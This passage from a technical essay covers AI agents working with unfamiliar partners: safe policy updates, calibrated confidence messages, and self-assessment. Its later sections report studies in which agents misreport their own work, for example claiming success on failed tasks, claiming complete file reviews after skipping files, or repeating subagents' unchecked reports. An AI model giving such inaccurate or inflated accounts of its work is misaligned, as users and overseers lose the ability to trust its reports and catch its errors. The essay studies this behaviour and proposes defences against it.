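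In the cooking game, worst-case training raised the average score instead of lowering it. The agent trained on an equal mix of partners should have had the best average on that mix if it had fully learned to play with them, so it probably hadn't finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners made training more efficient. A developer therefore can't assume either that caution will lower the average score or that it won't.

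The guarantee is much weaker for unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game, the worst score fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with new ones. The theory allows the worst case to drop by up to

ε × T² × R / 2,

where ε measures how far new partners' action probabilities can be from those of the nearest training partner, T is the number of rounds and R is the largest reward in a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and R was 5, so the allowed drop was 11.25 points. That is more than the whole worst-case score of 3, so the theory guaranteed nothing there, even though the agent did well.

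### Changing policy only when the data support it

A developer can instead keep the current policy until there is good evidence for a new one. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to new teammates. Seldonian methods let a developer specify unwanted behaviour and limit the probability that the chosen policy will show it. The paper's algorithm takes records of past interactions, several candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. It works out which types best explain the records, estimates how each candidate would have performed, and calculates a lower confidence bound for that performance. It then picks the candidate with the highest expected reward among those whose bound is above a preset threshold. If no candidate qualifies, it returns "No Solution".

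The developer can set the threshold at the old policy's performance, so a new policy must appear at least as good. Zorzi and colleagues describe earlier methods that give this kind of guarantee, though not for teamwork with unfamiliar partners.

In a simple coordination game, picking the policy with the best estimated reward without this safety check led to an unacceptable choice 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the amount of data. The Seldonian algorithm made no unacceptable choices, but it often made no choice at all. With 20 recorded episodes and the less strict of two statistical tests, it found a solution about a quarter of the time. In a larger food-gathering game, it found one about three-quarters of the time with 10,000 episodes.

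With ordinary partners, this approach delays improvement, because the agent keeps using the old policy until it has enough data to adopt a better one. Smaller improvements take longer to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that a new policy beats a known success rate of 40% takes about 20 trial tasks if its true rate is 70%, but about 2,400 if the known rate is 80% and the true rate is 82%.

The algorithm also assumes that teammates behave the same way in deployment as in the records and do not react to the agent's policy. The developer therefore can't use records from A to show that a policy is safe with B, and keeping the old policy isn't safe if that policy fails with B. In the running example, the developer would need a safe default, such as asking every time, for the first 20 or so tasks with B while collecting evidence for a permanent change.

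## Telling the partner how sure the agent is

While the agent is still gathering evidence about B, B has to decide how much to rely on the agent. A customer told that a booking has an 80% chance of going through may stop looking at other flights, but might keep looking if told 40%. Correcting the forecast the agent acts on does not help this customer unless the agent also reports the corrected number.

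A partner who knows the agent can correct for some of its forecasting errors. If the agent always forecasts 90%, A can learn to subtract 10 points. B would need to subtract 50 but has no past results to learn that from. An inflated forecast is therefore most misleading in the first few tasks with a new partner.

### Why a probability is more useful than a proposed action

Agents that work together often exchange only proposals, such as "turn right". Shi and colleagues show what this can lose. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have to answer a yes-or-no question. Three coin tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the probability that "yes" is right is

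p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Alice sees the first and third tosses, and Bob sees the second. Suppose the three tosses come up heads, tails, heads. Then p is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the better answer is "no".

| Speaker | Message if they exchange probabilities | Message if they exchange answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70%, because the terms that include Bob's toss average to zero | Yes |
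| Bob | 55%, because 70% tells him the first toss was heads and he knows the second was tails | Yes |
| Alice | 45%, because 55% tells her the second toss was tails | Yes |

If Bob's toss had been heads, he would have sent 85%, but his answer would still have been "yes", so Alice learns nothing from his answer. Over all possible tosses, exchanging answers leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time. This lowers the accuracy of the final answer only modestly, from 72.5% to 70%, but the gap can be larger when more of the evidence is split between the agents.

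Alice can only use Bob's 55% in this way if it means what it appears to mean. Shi and colleagues call the necessary condition conversation calibration. The first forecast has to be calibrated, and every later one has to stay correct among cases that share the partner's previous message:

P(action a is right | p_k, p_k−1) = p_k(a),

where p_k is the forecast sent in round k and p_k−1 is the one before it. Of the conversations in which Alice sent 70% and Bob replied with 55%, "yes" should be right in 55%.

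Two habits can break this condition. A speaker may exaggerate or understate its own evidence, and it may lean towards whatever its partner has just said. Shi and colleagues combine them in one formula:

reported forecast = 0.5 + c(p_k − 0.5) + λ(p_k−1 − 0.5).

Here p_k is the forecast the speaker should have sent. A speaker with c above 1 exaggerates, and λ measures how far it shifts its report towards its partner's last number. Suppose Bob has c = 0.8 and λ = 0.9, and Alice has just reported 70%. He then reports 72% when he should report 55%, and 96% when he should report 85%. Alice expects either 55% or 85%, and 72% is closer to 85%, so when his toss is tails and he reports 72%, she concludes that it was heads. If she knew his habits, she could still tell the two cases apart.

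### Raw and corrected probabilities in the maze

Shi and colleagues tested this idea on Davidson and colleagues' half-map mazes. The agents exchanged four messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. The researchers ran 30 mazes ten times each with four OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

Asking the models to state probabilities was not enough. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging proposed moves, or worse. The fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, improved slightly.

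For each model, the researchers then fitted a small neural network on 100 mazes to correct the agent's stated probabilities. The network took those probabilities and the partner's previous message as input, and learned how often each move turned out to be right. With corrected messages, every model solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as with raw probabilities.

Some of this gain had little to do with uncertainty. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced any forecast that favoured up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, so it had captured more than which moves are common.

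Sending more information did not help either. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano received its partner's full reply, including the reasoning, success fell close to zero. GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when working alone with the whole map, so the difficulty was probably in using the long messages.

### What happens to the correction when the partner changes

This kind of correction depends on both the agent and its partner. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues distorted the messages of small networks trained on the mazes. When the networks both misjudged their confidence and leaned towards their partner, a correction that also used the partner's previous message recovered nearly all of the lost success. That message means something different when it comes from a new partner, so the correction can go out of date even if the agent it was fitted to stays the same.

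The coin example shows how large the error can be. Suppose Alice has learned to correct for Bob's biases, and an unbiased colleague replaces him. Her correction would turn the colleague's accurate forecasts of 55% and 85% into 34% and 71%. In the maze, the part of the correction that discourages moving up or left would probably still work with a new partner, because it reflects the mazes, but the part that adjusts for the partner's messages might not. Shi and colleagues fitted and tested each correction with the same model, so their results do not show how much would carry over.

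Fan and colleagues built a similar dependence into their question-answering agents. They froze the first agent after training and used only its reports to train the second. They also increased the training weight of the words that depended most on the first agent's stated probability. This teaches the second agent to use that probability, but also how much to trust an 80% from one particular partner. With an overconfident partner, it might check too little.

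An agent can reduce this risk by sending its track record along with its forecast. For example, a new partner who is told "80%, and 12 of my last 20 forecasts of 80% were right" can correct for the agent's overconfidence. The record should come from work with partners as similar to the new one as possible.

### How people respond to a robot's confidence

People who are new to a robot have the same difficulty. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 people each guided a simulated robot past craters to a goal. They could let it drive itself, steer it themselves or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the robot displayed a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The stated confidence came from the robot's simulations for some participants and was random for others.

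Teams failed significantly less often with reports based on simulations than with no reports. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so not every avoided failure became a success. Abandoning may still have been sensible, because participants lost five bonus points for a failure and three for abandoning a task. Without the option to steer, abandoning would have been better whenever the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

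The reports hardly affected trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. Better driving had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by about one standard deviation.

Participants steered more when the agent reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, and they tended to do so even when the report was inaccurate. This is a good reason to check an agent's reports before showing them to new users, who may follow a bad forecast as readily as a good one. The researchers also warn that a report made before the task can go out of date during longer or more complex work, so an agent that lowers its forecast halfway through has to tell its partner.

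### Giving separate reasons for doubt

If the agent reports only a single number, the partner can't tell from it what to do about a low chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues address this with factorised machine self-confidence, which divides a machine's confidence into five parts. The last column of this table applies them to a booking assistant working with B.

| Factor | What it assesses | A possible reason for doubt with B |
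|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the machine understood what the user wants | "A morning flight" could mean before 9 or before noon |
| Model and data validity | Whether its model matches what it observes | B changes dates more often than the partner model predicts |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning method is good enough for the task | The assistant compared only a few of the possible routes |
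| Expected outcome | Whether its plan is likely to produce an acceptable result | The flight has few seats left |
| Past experience | How similar tasks turned out | The assistant has never finished a booking with a partner like B |

Any of these could lower a forecast to 40%, but they need different responses. B can explain what "morning" means, while only the developer can improve the planning method.

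So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations for only two factors, expected outcome and solver quality. To assess the expected outcome, the machine simulates the task many times and compares how far its scores rise above a minimum acceptable score with how far they fall below it. To assess solver quality, it compares its own planning results with those predicted for a slower, trusted method.

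*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) explains that this work assumed the other factors were ideal, as if the machine had understood the user and its model was correct. Those assumptions are the most likely to fail with an unfamiliar partner. An assistant that reported only the two computable factors could report high confidence with partner B while its partner model still described partner A.

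Israelsen and Ahmed also summarise an experiment in which 255 people each made 40 decisions about whether to send out a delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Seeing either factor, or both, clearly improved their scores, slightly increased their trust and barely changed how long they took. This supports reporting confidence to people, but it does not show that separate reasons work better than a single accurate forecast.

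### "Done" is also a forecast

An agent that declares a task complete is in effect saying it is nearly 100% sure that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that explicitly signal completion on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The agents reported success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. Some had looked up information without changing anything. Language models that judged the attempts often made the same mistake because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was finished. Simulated users of web-browsing agents also accepted many failed tasks, as an earlier section described.

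Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, had agents control a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent attempted each of 25 tasks three times and was supposed to end each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A separate program checked the result without telling the agent. The table covers two models, one of which ran in two kinds of control software. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

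| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 of 75 | 38 of 75 | 41 of 75 |
| Failures reported as successes | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| Failures reported as failures | 70.0% | 36.8% | 29.3% |
| Failures with no report | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported successes that were real | 95% | 73% | 73% |

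The missing reports come from attempts that ran out of time or tool calls. They explain why Claude Opus 5 seems to make fewer false claims in Claude Code. Of the failed attempts that it reported on, it called 48% successes in both kinds of software. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 18%, but from only 17 attempts.

A partner who hears "done" needs to know how often it is true, and this depends on the partner too. Suppose the agent in the running example reports all its successes correctly and a quarter of its failures as successes. With A, it succeeds in 80% of tasks and wrongly reports success in another 5%, so "done" is true 94% of the time. With B, it succeeds in 40% and wrongly reports success in another 15%, so "done" is true only 73% of the time. The agent misreports the same share of its failures with both partners, but it fails more often with B.

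### Claims about work the agent did not do

Some false claims are about the work itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on up to five file-review tasks each, such as a security audit, with defects planted in the files. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file uncovered, although every model could have fitted all the files into its context.

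Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In 52.8%, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The claims mattered, because the agents also missed more of the planted defects:

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
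| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs came from a proof-checking task whose defects were hard to find, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. A reader who believed a false claim of completeness would expect the agent to have missed about a third of the defects, but it had missed more than half.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

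In another test, six models had to delegate part of the review to subagents, which are other agents that the main agent starts and directs. With delegation, the models were more likely to cover every file, but when they still missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading. Among the Claude models, this share was higher than without delegation. One possible reason is that the main agent repeats what its subagents report without checking it.

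### Work reports to real developers

Only one of these four studies of false claims used conversations with real users. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from logs that developers had agreed to share. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what they supported. This is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, so we can't compare it directly with the shares of failed tasks above.

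The researchers also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent the changes to the wrong place.

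Dealing with such a claim took users an average of 4.3 further messages and the agent 12.7 minutes of recorded work. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures cover only errors that users noticed, and false claims that nobody challenged may have done more damage.

A model can catch many of these errors before the partner sees them. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the agent's records, using a list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

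Like a bug search, this check can't find errors the partner introduced, such as a wrong travel date. None of the four studies compared familiar partners with unfamiliar ones, so we don't know whether agents make more false claims with partners like B.

### What to put in the report

Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent state what each claim covers, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the supporting evidence and what remains unverified. For an unfamiliar partner, the agent should add a forecast and explain how far the partner resembles those in its tests. The booking assistant's report to B might contain:

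| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The forecast | "This booking has about a 40% chance of being right. If you confirm the dates first, the chance is about 70%." |
| What it is based on | "Of my first 20 bookings with you, 8 were right." |
| How far the partner resembles those tested | "You have changed the date three times. Only 3% of customers in my tests changed it that often." |
| What the agent did not check | "I have not checked whether your return date is final." |

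B can see from the second forecast what would help. The assistant also has to say whether "right" means a correct record or a satisfied customer. If it has no results with B yet, it should say its forecast is based on results with other customers, or B may assume it reflects their own bookings.

If the partner is another agent, the same information can go into a few fixed fields. The maze results are one reason to keep such messages short. Another is that a number is easier to correct than a paragraph of reasoning.

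An agent can also express too much doubt. If developers penalise only false claims, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out work it did. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work, and scoring the report separately from the task. They have not yet tested how their recommendations affect people's decisions. A developer could test this by showing the three reports to people who have never used the agent and recording whether they accept the work, check it or do it themselves.
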